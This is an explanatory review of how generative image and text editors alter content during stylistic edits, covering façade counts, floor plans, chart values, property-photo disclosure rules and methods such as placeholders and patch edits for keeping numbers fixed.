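Suppose a façade has twelve windows and its watercolour version also has twelve, but one original window has vanished and a new one has appeared elsewhere. Both shares are then 11/12, whereas a plain count would miss the error. Lassoued and colleagues validated their method on photographic edits, so before using it on drawings and paintings, someone would have to test whether it can find objects in them.

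For a single picture with a few objects, counting by eye is quicker than any of these methods. Marking each object on both the original and the edited picture helps, because it also shows whether something, such as a window, has moved.

### Retouching with a recent editor

The mildest style edits change only brightness and colour. In *Mitigating Content Shift and Hallucination in GenAI Image Editing via Structural Refinement*, Zhao and Brown (2026) studied such edits with Nano Banana, Google's image editor. They asked it to improve the tones of ordinary photographs and to brighten dark ones. Neither task requires moving or adding anything.

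They still found that pictures shifted or warped, that details in faces and text became distorted, and that the editor invented content, such as clouds in the sky and extra people in the background. The extra people change the count in an edit that was meant to alter only the style.

Zhao and Brown measured the damage by comparing each picture's edges (the lines where brightness changes sharply) before and after the edit, using a score that equals 1 when the edges are identical.

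| Method | Tone edits | Dark photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Neural Preset (changes colours only) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Zhao and Brown's correction of the Nano Banana output | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Zhao and Brown picked 285 scenes in which the editor's mistakes were visible, so the first column does not describe typical results. In the dark photographs, part of the difference arises because the editor removes graininess, a change users would welcome. A small shift of the whole scene also lowers the score, as it does with pixel measures.

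Neural Preset does so well because it adjusts each pixel's colour without regard to the pixel's position or neighbours, so it can make a window bluer but can't move it. An ordinary colour filter can't move objects either, so it is a safe choice for someone who only wants a warmer or brighter picture.

### What one picture shows about size

A single photograph doesn't establish how large anything is. In a simple camera model, an object of height H at distance Z appears in the picture with height

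h = f × H / Z,

where f depends on the lens. A door 2 metres high at a distance of 10 metres looks the same as one 4 metres high at 20 metres. To recover real sizes, a viewer needs something of known size in the picture, or information about the camera and the distance.

An edit is easier to check because it only has to be compared with the source. Suppose a house front in the original is 800 pixels wide and its door is 200 pixels wide, a ratio of 0.25. In the watercolour version, the house front is still 800 pixels wide but the door is 180, so the ratio is 0.225 and the door is 10% narrower. The check doesn't require the real width of the house front, but if that is 12 metres, the door has gone from 3 metres to 2.7.

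The ratio is less reliable if the viewpoint changes, since perspective shrinks the far end of a wall more than the near end. For four points A, B, C and D in order along a straight line, a different quantity stays the same from every viewpoint:

(AC × BD) / (BC × AD).

The cross-ratio of four evenly spaced points, such as the centres of four windows in a row, is (2 × 2) / (1 × 3) = 4/3. If the edited picture gives a clearly different value, the spacing has changed, because perspective cannot alter the cross-ratio. Lens distortion and errors in marking the points cause small differences, so the check needs some tolerance.

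Viewers judge a room's size by its furniture, so if an editor draws a sofa at 80% of its proper size, the room will look about 25% wider (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), even if the walls haven't moved. A check that compares only the walls would miss this error.

Image editors don't seem to control size precisely. In Qian and colleagues' tests, GPT-Image-1 succeeded at only 45% of requests to make something larger or smaller, its lowest result among nine kinds of edit. A vision-language model judged the results by answering multiple-choice questions, and it may have misjudged some of the smaller changes. These tests covered requested size changes, so they are weak evidence of how often sizes change when nobody asks.

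### Façades

The front of a building has a regular structure, which a program can describe with a façade grammar, a set of rules that divides the front into floors, each floor into sections, and each section into windows, doors and wall. This makes the number of floors and the size of the windows explicit values that a user or a program can read.

*Pro-DG* (Plocharski, Swidzinski and Musialski, 2025) combines such a grammar with an image generator. The system works out a façade's grammar from a labelled photograph, and the user can then change the grammar, for instance by adding a floor. The system rearranges the edges of the original picture to fit the new structure and gives the resulting edge map to ControlNet, an add-on that steers the generator towards a given outline.

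An edge map constrains the generator much more than a text instruction does, since it marks where every window should go. But the generator still produces all the pixels, and it may draw a window slightly too wide or turn a stray line into something else. When trees, cables or people blocked part of the original façade, their edges also ended up in the edge map and led to messy results.

The grammar can fail before the generator starts. Some façades are too irregular for the rules to describe, and the program sometimes recovers the wrong structure from a simple façade. In either case, the edge map accurately reproduces an incorrect description of the building.

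Plocharski and colleagues tested the system on 50 façades, but they measured similarity of appearance. They also asked 105 people to compare results from 20 of the façades. Most preferred the new system to a simpler use of ControlNet for realism and for keeping the look of the building, but the vote was closer on how well the picture followed the intended structure. Neither the measurements nor the survey gives an error rate for windows or an average error in their widths.

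The system is meant for changing a building's structure, but the same tools could check whether a restyled image preserves it. A program could extract the grammar from the original and edited images and compare the two. If only the style changed, the floor count, window count and proportions should match, within the accuracy of the extraction.

In *Sketch-Based Facade Renovation With Generative AI Models*, Booranamaitree, Du and colleagues (2026) also use ControlNet, in their case to turn sketches of old factories into realistic pictures of renovated ones. They report that the results preserve the geometry of the original buildings, but they support this only with example pictures and leave numerical evaluation to future work. An architect would therefore have to measure each result before relying on it.

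### Floor plans and technical drawings

Floor plans provide the clearest measurements of changed dimensions. *Tokenization Allows Multimodal Large Language Models to Understand, Generate and Edit Architectural Floor Plans* (2026) tested four models on 2,308 plans. The models had to add or remove rooms while leaving the rest of the plan unchanged. The main measure is the overlap between the edited plan and the correct one, where 1 means that every room is in exactly the right place.

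| Plan | Overlap with the correct plan | Right types of room | Right neighbouring rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before any edit | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| HouseMind (specialised model) | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Both general editors left the plans much further from the correct answer than they were before editing. An overlap of 0.57 indicates a large error for a floor plan, equivalent to moving a 4-metre-wide room sideways by about 1.1 metres (2.9 / 5.1 ≈ 0.57). An overlap of 0.29 is equivalent to moving it by about 2.2 metres.

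Qwen-Image-Edit kept nearly the right set of rooms but put many of them in the wrong place or gave them the wrong shape. Counts and dimensions therefore need separate checks, since someone who checked only that the plan still had two bedrooms and a bathroom would have passed many of these edits.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general editors. HouseMind, the paper's own model, was trained on this kind of plan, while the researchers ran Qwen-Image-Edit in a compressed form to fit it on one graphics card. Some instructions also didn't specify the position or size of a new room, which lowers the overlap even for a reasonable edit. In a few examples with larger models, GPT-5 usually followed the instruction but slightly altered the existing layout, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat worse.

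The same paper suggests caution about using a general model as the judge. When the researchers asked vision-language models to read a plan, the models were off by several square metres on the area of an average room, while HouseMind's error was below 0.6 square metres. A model with errors that large can't be used to check whether a small bathroom has kept its size.

HouseMind represents a floor plan as separate rooms rather than pixels, which helps explain its accuracy. It does not yet handle doors, windows or furniture, so it could not detect whether a door had moved.

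Technical drawings have had even less testing. They show each dimension twice, as a printed number and as the length of a line. On a 1:50 drawing, a wall marked 3,600 mm should be 72 mm long. If a restyled version keeps the number but the line is 68 mm long, the line represents a wall of 3,400 mm and no longer matches the number.

A check should therefore compare the numbers with those in the source and then divide each line's length by its printed value. On a drawing with a single scale, this ratio should be the same for every dimension. The ratio would catch a wall that had moved while its number stayed the same, but not one whose number had changed to match, so the comparison with the source has to come first. Zhao and Brown found distorted text in retouched photographs, which suggests that the printed numbers are at risk too.

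### Altered photographs of property

Altered pictures of homes have led to complaints and new rules. Loc (2026) reports in *AI-enhanced property photos raise transparency concerns* that British estate agents use AI for edits ranging from repainting walls to adding lawns that don't exist. Edelson (2026), in a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, describes tools that can replace a kitchen, hide damp or add a fireplace.

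Somebody probably wanted the change in such cases, though the effect on a buyer is the same if nobody did. These cases show how convincing a false room can be, but not how often an editor changes a room when the user only wanted better lighting.

Since 1 January 2026, California has required disclosure of digitally altered pictures in property advertisements (The Real Deal, 2026). According to the California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries*, an agent who uses such a picture must say on or next to it that it has been altered, and link to the unaltered original. The law, AB 723, exempts common adjustments such as sharpening, colour correction, cropping and exposure, though a California State Assembly analysis notes that this applies only if they "do not change the representation of the real property".

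This is close to the distinction between style and content, and it depends on the result as well as the request. Under that wording, an agent who used a generative editor to brighten a photograph would presumably lose the exemption if the editor also removed a window. The agent would have to compare the two pictures to know whether it had.

Compliance with disclosure rules seems poor so far. *Most AI-altered listings go undisclosed, California law bans it* (Delozier, 2026) reports that more than 90% of altered pictures had no visible disclosure on the image, in the caption or in nearby text. The originals may also be missing, as *The New Challenge For Apartment Managers* (Bisnow, 2026) reports that apartment owners often don't keep old copies of their photographs and may need to have new ones taken.

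Other places are considering similar rules. *Limits on AI in real estate photos introduced* (Post Journal, 2026) describes a New York State bill on disclosure, and Edelson reports that New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, is promoting a labelling requirement for landlords and brokers. Arsenych (2026) reports in *AI is becoming more common in real estate photos* that Ontario's real estate regulator is also taking action.

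California's requirement to provide the original is more useful than a label alone, which shows only that something in the picture has changed. A buyer with both pictures can count the windows in each and compare the width of the bed with the width of the room.

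## Data values in restyled charts and diagrams

A chart is a stricter test of a stylistic edit than a photograph, because software drew it from known numbers. A change of colour or font should leave every bar height, axis value and label as it was, and anyone with the data can check. In published tests, image models that redraw a chart often damage it even when asked to change only its style. Models that write new plotting code can lose data too, mainly by misreading the original chart. Most of these tests rely on ratings from a model judge, which show roughly how badly the charts were damaged but not how many bars changed height.

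### A bar that no longer matches its label

A hypothetical bar chart shows daily visits to three clinics. Its axis runs from 0 to 100 over a height of 400 pixels, so each visit takes up 4 pixels. A user asks an image model for softer colours and a rounder font, and the new version looks fine.

| Clinic | Printed label | Bar height before | Bar height after | Value the new bar shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
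| North | 62 | 248 pixels | 248 pixels | 62 |
| South | 48 | 192 pixels | 192 pixels | 48 |
| West | 35 | 140 pixels | 160 pixels | 40 |

The last column comes from measuring each bar against the axis:

value = a + (b − a) × h / H.

Here a and b are the axis values at the bottom and top, H is the distance between them in pixels, and h is the bar's height. For West, this gives 0 + 100 × 160 / 400 = 40.

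Few readers would notice the error, since West still has the shortest bar and its label is still 35. Comparing the printed numbers wouldn't reveal it either, because none of them changed. But anyone judging by the bars would put West 8 visits behind South instead of 13.

The axis can change too. If the model had kept the bars the same but changed the top axis number from 100 to 80, every bar would read too low, and North would appear to have about 50 visits. A full check therefore compares the printed labels with the data and the axis numbers with the original axis, and then measures the bars.

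### Colour, font and data edits in FigEdit

Li and colleagues' FigEdit benchmark contains 30,836 edited figures across ten chart types. The team made the correct version of each edit by changing the chart's specification and redrawing it. They then gave four image-editing models the original chart and an instruction to edit it, leaving everything else unchanged. GPT-4o compared each result with the correct version and scored it from 1 to 5 for following the instruction and for preserving the rest of the chart, including its data values.

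The table gives the two scores in that order.

| Edit | GPT-Image | OmniGen2 | InstructPix2Pix | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the colour of the data | 4.34 / 3.84 | 3.63 / 3.32 | 2.66 / 2.76 | 2.09 / 1.84 |
| Increase font size | 4.05 / 4.05 | 2.12 / 3.02 | 2.48 / 2.10 | 1.74 / 1.50 |
| Decrease font size | 2.70 / 4.15 | 2.10 / 3.05 | 2.02 / 1.77 | 1.61 / 1.50 |
| Copy a style from another chart | 3.06 / 3.57 | 1.53 / 2.14 | 2.20 / 2.60 | 1.30 / 1.25 |
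| Add a data point | 3.07 / 3.69 | 1.86 / 2.10 | 1.21 / 2.66 | 1.04 / 1.61 |
| Remove a data point | 3.10 / 3.34 | 1.38 / 1.59 | 1.59 / 1.83 | 1.41 / 1.68 |

GPT-Image preserved the charts best. Colour and font edits should leave a chart's content unchanged, but its preservation scores averaged only 3.84 for colour edits and about 4.1 for font edits. Its data edits did not score much lower. The gap was much larger for OmniGen2, which scored 3.0 to 3.3 for preservation on colour and font edits and 1.6 to 2.1 on data edits.

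These averages do not show how many charts ended up with a wrong value. An editor could average 3.84 by damaging every chart slightly or by ruining a few, and the scores also reflect titles and labels.

The 3,400 style-transfer edits are narrower than their name suggests, because a typical instruction asks the model to copy just one property, such as the background colour, from a reference chart. GPT-Image's preservation score of 3.57 for these edits deserves some caution, because another figure in the same results table looks wrong. GPT-Image scores 1.71 in that table for preservation across all single edits, but at least 3.34 for each of the eight kinds of single edit in a separate breakdown.

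### Why pixel similarity stays high

Most of a chart is empty background, so a wrong bar affects very few pixels. Suppose the clinic chart measures 800 by 600 pixels and each bar is 40 pixels wide. The extra height of the West bar covers 20 × 40 = 800 pixels out of 480,000, or one in 600. If each of those pixels is off by half the full brightness range, the average squared error is 0.5² / 600 ≈ 0.0004. On the decibel scale for pixel fidelity, the score is

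10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.0004) ≈ 34 decibels.

No editor averaged more than 14 decibels on any of FigEdit's five tasks in peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel. A chart that matched the reference except for one badly wrong bar would easily outscore them all, while a correct chart shifted a few pixels to the left could score lower than the wrong one.

Structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, has the same weakness. GPT-Image's structural similarity stayed between 0.728 and 0.734 on all eight kinds of single edit, although its preservation scores ranged from 3.34 to 4.43. Imagen 4 had the highest structural similarity on all eight, but the judge gave it the lowest preservation score on seven.

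### Scoring by question and answer

*Factuality Matters* (Zhuo, Han and colleagues, 2025) replaced the overall rating with many small questions. Its benchmark, StructBench, has 1,714 items, including charts, tables, mathematical figures and scientific diagrams. For each item, GPT-5 described the correct picture in detail and turned the description into questions about single facts, such as the colour of a line or the value on a label. GPT-5 then answered the same questions from the edited picture, and a model compared the two sets of answers.

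The questions also needed checking, since GPT-5 at first answered only about 80% of them correctly even when given the correct pictures. After the team split compound questions and rewrote unclear ones, accuracy rose above 95%.

For edits, the scoring separates two kinds of question. If the expected answer fits both the source and the correct result, the question tests preservation (P). If it fits only the correct result, the question tests whether the model made the change (F). The final score is

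accuracy = 0.1 × P + 0.9 × F.

The heavy weight on F keeps a model from scoring well by returning the picture unchanged, and of the weightings the team tried, this one agreed best with human preferences. But it makes the total almost useless as a measure of preservation, because a model that makes every requested change and gets half of the other details wrong still scores 0.05 + 0.9 = 95%.

Zhuo and colleagues report editing results for 15 models, whose overall accuracy ranged from 8% to 67%. These are some of the models' scores on charts.

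| Model | Colour edits | Number edits | All chart edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 69% | 60% | 63% |
| The team's own model | 64% | 33% | 51% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 62% | 36% | 47% |
| GPT-Image | 55% | 33% | 46% |
| Nano Banana | 54% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen-Edit | 42% | 23% | 30% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 8% | 3% | 6% |

Colour edits were easier than number edits for all of these models, as in FigEdit. Nano Banana 2.0 gained most on number edits, scoring 24 points more than the next best model in the table. Nine tenths of the colour score depends on whether the new colour was right, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of the recoloured charts had wrong data.

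### Text that should have survived a font change

LayerWiseBench, published in September 2026 in *Charts Are Beyond Pixels*, comes closer to testing restyling directly. Zhong, Hou and colleagues selected 568 font and style edits that should have left the wording of a piece of text unchanged, then used text-recognition software to read that part of each edited chart.

| Editor | Text exactly right | Average similarity of the text |
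|---|---|---|
| OmniGen2 | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 36% | 57% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 7% | 49% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 1% | 12% |

Even the best editor kept the exact text in fewer than half the cases. Zhong and colleagues used only text that the recognition software read identically in the source and the correct result, which rules out many recognition errors. However, the software looked at the same rectangle in every version, so if an editor moved or rescaled the chart, legible text could have fallen outside the rectangle and counted as lost. This may explain part of the very low score for FLUX.1 Kontext, whose pictures the team had to resize to match the originals. The results also don't separate numbers from words.

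The benchmark's main score is lower still, at 1.5% to 4.9% across 4,614 edits of all kinds. It compares the edited chart with the correct one, pixel by pixel:

score = correct pixels in the area to be edited / (all pixels in that area + wrong pixels elsewhere).

FLUX.1 Kontext got 22% of the pixels right in the areas it was meant to edit and 79% right elsewhere. For an edit that should change 5% of the picture, those rates give a score of 0.05 × 0.22 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.21) ≈ 4%. Slight colour changes across the background can cause much of the loss, so a score this low doesn't mean that 96% of the chart is wrong.

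Zhong and colleagues also looked separately at edits in which shapes overlap, as in a chart with several filled areas. Here a model can draw every shape correctly and still hide data by putting the wrong one in front. All four editors did worst on these edits. Seven vision-language models were asked which of two overlapping shapes in a chart was in front, and they answered correctly 50% to 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They would therefore be unreliable for checking whether a restyled area chart had kept its layers in order.

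### Newer editors

LayerWiseBench tested four older editors, so its results can't show how current models perform. *ChartE3* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from FigEdit's, tested two stronger models in January 2026. GPT-5.1 scored each editor out of 5 on how well it had kept the parts of the chart that the instruction didn't mention.

| Edit | Nano Banana | GPT-Image-1.5 | Qwen-Image-Edit |
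|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 4.82 | 4.55 | 3.91 |
| Font | 4.74 | 4.53 | 3.27 |
| Change a value | 4.61 | 4.15 | 2.82 |
| Filter the data | 4.07 | 3.42 | 2.30 |

Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1.5 scored well above every model in FigEdit for colour and font edits. A more lenient judge probably doesn't explain the difference, because OmniGen2 and InstructPix2Pix were tested in both benchmarks and scored lower here than in FigEdit. For colour edits, OmniGen2 scored 2.43 here and 3.32 in FigEdit.

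The judge ranked pairs of edited charts in the same order as people 87% of the time. But it rated whether the charts looked consistent, and nobody measured the bars. It might well have given full marks to the clinic chart, which had one bar 20 pixels too tall. Laban and colleagues found that model judges of text documents also tend to overrate work that looks intact.

*PaintBench* (2026), the June benchmark that supplied the pixel score for LayerWiseBench, found less encouraging results for newer models. Nano Banana 2 got 77% of the pixels right in the areas that should have stayed the same and GPT-Image-2 got 68%, compared with 76% for the older Qwen-Image-Edit. These are averages over 20 editing tasks that were not specific to charts, and small colour shifts may again account for many of the wrong pixels. Still, the scores suggest that models have improved more at making the requested change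 than at leaving the rest of the image alone.

### Tables, diagrams and infographics

Numbers also appear in tables, labelled diagrams and infographics, where model performance has been measured less often. On StructBench, which has the widest coverage, Nano Banana 2.0 scored 91% on edits to tables, 73% on graph diagrams, 71% on scientific figures and 65% on mathematical ones, compared with 63% on charts. Tables may be easier because each value appears only as text, whereas a chart also represents it by a length or a position. But the requested edits also differed, and all of these scores mainly reflect whether the model made those edits.

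Infographics contain a lot of text, which many image editors could not handle until recently. *InfoEdit* (2026), a benchmark for infographic editing, excluded many earlier models because they could not reliably produce complete, legible text. A newer model may print all the text clearly, but a wrong number is harder to spot when it is clear than when it is smudged.

### Recovering the code from a picture

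A model can also restyle a chart by looking at it and writing plotting code that reproduces it in the new style, instead of redrawing the picture itself. Ordinary software then draws the chart from the code, so the text will be sharp and the bars will match the numbers in the code, but those numbers may not match the original chart.

In November 2026, Bian, Liu and colleagues measured this loss in *Beyond Static Charts*. In their benchmark, ChartInt, a model is given only a picture of a chart and must write code that draws a new one. GPT-4o then scores the new chart's data from 1 to 5.

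| Model | Reproduce the chart | Adjust its style | Copy another chart's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.77 | 4.21 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.69 | 3.99 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.44 | 4.08 | 2.22 |

All three models reproduced the data less faithfully when they also had to change the style. Scores fell by a moderate 0.4 to 0.7 points, even though the extra instruction concerned only the look of the chart. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro left out data labels from the original.

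Copying the style of a second chart caused far more damage. GPT-4o, an older model also in the test, turned a line chart into a bar chart because the reference chart had bars. FigEdit's style transfers probably did less damage with GPT-Image because the instruction named the single property to copy, whereas in ChartInt the model has to work out which features of the second chart are style. A user who wants two charts to match would do better to list the colours and fonts than to supply an example.

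Bian and colleagues also used text recognition to compare the words and numbers in each chart with those in the correct version. Two strings match if their similarity is at least 0.85, which allows for recognition errors but also lets some wrong numbers through. For example, "$12,480" and "$12,980" match because they share six of their seven characters in the same order, which gives a similarity of 0.857. Shorter numbers with one wrong digit fall below the threshold. The check is therefore most likely to miss changes in charts with large amounts of money.

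More reasoning doesn't always help a model read a chart. In *REChart*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on how long models could reason before writing the chart code. Longer reasoning improved the charts up to a point. As the limit rose, the reasoning of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, overlooked fewer details but increasingly described chart elements that weren't there.

An image's resolution limits how precisely even a perfect reader can recover values from a chart. In the clinic chart, changing a value by 0.1 moves the top of its bar by 0.4 pixels, so 34.6 and 34.7 look almost identical. Printed labels remove this limit, but many charts don't have them.

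Loose checks can also let errors into the benchmarks. When ChartE3's source charts came without code, Li, Sun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write it, and they accepted the code if the chart it produced had an image-embedding similarity to the original above 0.7. Such embeddings change very little when one bar is wrong. Three people later inspected the samples, but any misread value they missed would have ended up in the "correct" answer, and a model that kept the true value would have lost marks.

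Similar methods exist for diagrams, posters and slides. *DrawAI* (Cao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists every element in a picture, then writes code to rebuild it as an editable file, comparing the result with the original for up to five rounds. Cao and colleagues point out that breaking a picture into separate objects can omit content or distort the layout. Pasting in the whole picture as a single image would avoid those errors, but the labels would no longer be editable.

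### How the errors differ

Redrawing and code recovery tend to produce different errors, so they need different checks. When an image model redraws a chart, it draws each bar and its label separately, and either can change without the other. Measuring the bars against their labels will often reveal the error, even without the original data.

Plotting code normally draws a bar and its label from the same number. If a model misreads the value for West as 45, the new chart will show 45 in both the bar and the label, so a checker can find the error only by comparing the chart with the original or, better, with the data. But the code lists all its values in one place, so a program can quickly compare them with a spreadsheet.

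The scores for the two methods come from different charts and different judges, so they don't show which method loses more data overall. For a chart with printed labels, recovering the code seems better because the model can read each value as text and a person can check the list of values. For a dense chart without labels, either method may change the data.

### Editing the original code

A model that has the original plotting code or chart file can change the style without reading values from a picture. People often lose this option when they restyle a chart in a drawing program, which breaks the chart's link to its data. *TailVis* (2026) describes a tool that lets designers restyle a chart by working directly on the picture and writes each change back into the chart's specification.

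Slide editors can also separate data from style. *EditPPT* (2026) gives its model one tool for changing the values in a chart and another for changing the colours, so a program could permit only the second during a stylistic edit. *SLIDEFORGE* (2026) recolours slide elements with a table that assigns a new colour to each old one, leaving sizes and positions untouched. Each old colour must always become the same new one, so elements in the same category still share a colour. That rule alone wouldn't stop two old colours from becoming the same new one, which would make two categories in a chart indistinguishable.

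When a chart exists only as an image, *SLIDEFORGE* can still fall back on redrawing it. In its example prompt, GPT-Image-2 must restyle a line chart while keeping the axis, labels, line colours and values identical. The prompt is about as explicit as it could be, but the model still has to redraw every line.

Even with the original code, a change to the axis range can mislead readers without altering any data. Bian and colleagues include axis attributes among the things a style adjustment may change. If the clinic chart's axis started at 30 instead of 0, the West bar would be 5 units tall and the South bar 18. West would appear to have just over a quarter as many visits as South, when it has almost three quarters as many. A check on chart code should therefore treat the axis range as content, like the data, unless the user has asked for a new range.

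## Keeping numbers fixed by construction

Checking a rewrite reveals a changed dose only after the model has changed it. Users can also make such a change less likely, or rule it out by having ordinary software copy the number into the rewrite. The table lists five ways to protect numbers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the model receives | What comes out | What protects the number |
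|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation instruction | The source and a request to leave the figures alone | A new text | The model's compliance |
| Check and retry | The source, again after each failed attempt | The first version that passes | A rule that rejects mismatches |
| Patch edit | The source | A list of replacements for a program to apply | The program leaves everything else alone |
| Placeholders | The source with a marker in place of each number | A new text with the numbers put back | The model never writes the number |
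| Image mask | A picture and an area to edit | The edited area inside the old picture | The other pixels come from the source |

Restyling a chart through its plotting code counts as a patch edit.

### Asking the model to preserve

The best measurement of how well an instruction to preserve content works comes from code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) studied over-editing, in which a model fixes a bug but also rewrites code that was fine. They put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest correct repair, which changed a single token in about half the cases. For one function, the smallest repair changed one line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both versions passed the same five tests.

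Their main measure is

excess = d(model's version, faulty version) − d(smallest repair, faulty version),

where d is the number of tokens that have to change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

Each model received two requests to fix the function, one of which added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, this clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and every setting improved. The share of functions that passed their tests also rose by 2.3 percentage points. The settings with the largest excess improved most. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits, barely changed.

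However, two thirds of the excess remained. A reviewer read 100 of the larger repairs and judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes, so some of the excess was legitimate, but 79 contained unnecessary edits. A model labelled about a third of the most heavily over-edited repairs as changing the function's outputs or side effects, which is comparable to changing a fact in a text.

Training can also strengthen the habit of making small edits. Zhu and colleagues tested a small model on kinds of bug it had not seen in training, and its excess editing was 0.189 when they had rewarded only correct repairs, compared with 0.050 when they had also rewarded small edits.

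These results may not carry over fully to prose, because a change of tone affects more of the text than a bug fix does. The instruction is still worth adding, since it takes little effort and a stricter prompt also seemed to help in Luo and colleagues' small test on medical messages. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the models in Singh and colleagues' study were told to keep every number and still lost clinical facts.

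### Checking and trying again

A program can keep numbers fixed by rejecting any rewrite that changes them. *ReCast* (2026) describes a system that changes the names and topics in a chart's data and in a question about the chart, but keeps the numbers. If a rewrite fails the number check, the system generates another.

A retry removes only the errors that the check can detect. Suppose that 10% of rewrites lose a number and another 2% swap two figures, which a comparison of numerals cannot detect. If the program keeps trying until a rewrite passes, the share of accepted rewrites with an error is

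2 / (100 − 10) ≈ 2.2%.

That is much better than the original 12%, but the remaining errors are all ones the check misses. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that gets a passage wrong once will probably get it wrong again. The program therefore needs a limit on attempts and a fallback, such as returning the source unchanged.

A model can also check the edit. In *ACE* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues describe a slide editor with a model judge that reads a list of the elements the editor modified, added or removed. The judge scores the edit from 0 to 5 and writes a criticism, which becomes the next instruction. The loop stops at a score of 4 or after three passes, and 66% of tasks needed only one pass. In blind comparisons, people preferred the corrected version 81% of the time.

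Some later passes made the slides worse, so Jang and colleagues added a rule that returns an earlier version when the judge's score falls. This rule removed every decline they had observed. The score measures how well the edit followed the instruction, so a user who cares about the numbers would have to add a separate check for them.

### Patch edits and diffs

A diff lists the differences between two versions of a file. It suits small edits because a person can review the changes without rereading the whole document.

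Zeng, Yu and colleagues (*Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, 2025) used diffs to build InstrEditBench, a set of more than 30,000 editing tasks on Wikipedia articles, scientific documents, code and database queries. A model carried out each instruction, and the version-control program git sorted the result into replaced, deleted, inserted and unchanged text. A model judge then compared these differences with the instruction so that the team could discard bad edits. If the instruction was to correct a heading, a changed number three paragraphs later would show up as an extra replacement.

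The team trained small models called FineEdit on these tasks and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an edited text shares with a reference version and equals 1 for an exact match. The best FineEdit model scored 0.92 overall, against 0.83 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But on Wikipedia text, the closest of the four categories to ordinary prose, Gemini 2.0 Flash outscored FineEdit, 0.91 to 0.85.

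Like other similarity scores, BLEU barely changes when a digit is wrong. FineEdit makes targeted edits more often, but it also regenerates the whole text, so it can't guarantee that the rest stays unchanged, as a patch would.

Software can guarantee that text stays unchanged by copying it from the original after the model has finished. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a software-testing tool that does this. A model marks the parts of a program that the tool may vary, but it has to output the entire program and sometimes drops a word between the marked parts. The tool therefore keeps only the marked parts of the model's output and copies the rest from the original. An editor could likewise accept a model's new sentences for a leaflet and copy the dosage table from the source.

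#### Damage outside the patch

A correct patch can still leave the document inconsistent. If a model converts a table from grams to kilograms, a later sentence about "the 200 g portion in the table" no longer matches it. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a map of which sections, figures and tables refer to or depend on one another. For each edit, the model receives the part to be edited and the parts connected to it. Across six models, documents were consistent after 56.6% of edits when the model was given the whole document and after 76.5% when it had the map.

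Files also contain things readers don't normally see. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three AI agents on OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. To pass, an agent had to make every required change and leave all protected content and structure unchanged.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50) | 86% | 58% | 84% |
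| Medium (70) | 53% | 50% | 63% |
| Hard (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most tasks were content updates, not style edits, but the side effects are relevant to both. Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible, which comparing cell values would not reveal. In a medium task, WorkBuddy apparently replaced a formula for an average with its current result, which was correct but would no longer update with the data. In another, WorkBuddy moved a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the condition that the invoice comply with the rules.

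Such damage was fairly common even in outputs that made all the requested changes. On the medium tasks, 8 of the 45 WorkBuddy outputs that met every requirement for those changes failed a preservation check, as did 5 of Codex's 49. Damage alone doesn't explain the zeros on the hard tasks, because none of the scored outputs there met all the requirements for the requested changes either.

Partial scores can hide these failures. Wu and Wu made 50 test files that each combined a correct edit with one unrelated change. The strict rule rejected all of them, but their average partial score was 90 out of 100.

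The strict rule is sometimes wrong too. It rejected one chart because the agent entered an exact value where the reference answer was rounded. Nobody has systematically compared the verdicts with human judgement, and the agents did not all run under the same conditions, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them.

Models may not make patch edits even when they have the tools to do so. The models that Laban and colleagues tested on DELEGATE-52 seldom used their file tools for small changes.

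### Placeholders

When a rewrite changes every sentence in a document, a program can replace each number with a marker, store the number in a table, send the marked text to the model and put the numbers back afterwards. For example, the marker N1 could stand for 4,000 mg and N2 for 2,000 mg.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Adults may take up to 4,000 mg a day. People with liver disease should take no more than 2,000 mg. |
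| Sent to the model | Adults may take up to [N1] a day. People with liver disease should take no more than [N2]. |
| Good rewrite | You can take up to [N1] a day, or [N2] at most if you have liver disease. |
| Bad rewrite | If you have liver disease, take no more than [N1] a day. Otherwise, you can take up to [N2]. |
| Bad rewrite, restored | If you have liver disease, take no more than 4,000 mg a day. Otherwise, you can take up to 2,000 mg. |

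In the bad rewrite, each placeholder appears exactly once and the program restores it correctly, so numeral recall and precision are both 1. But according to the rewritten leaflet, patients with liver disease can take twice their limit.

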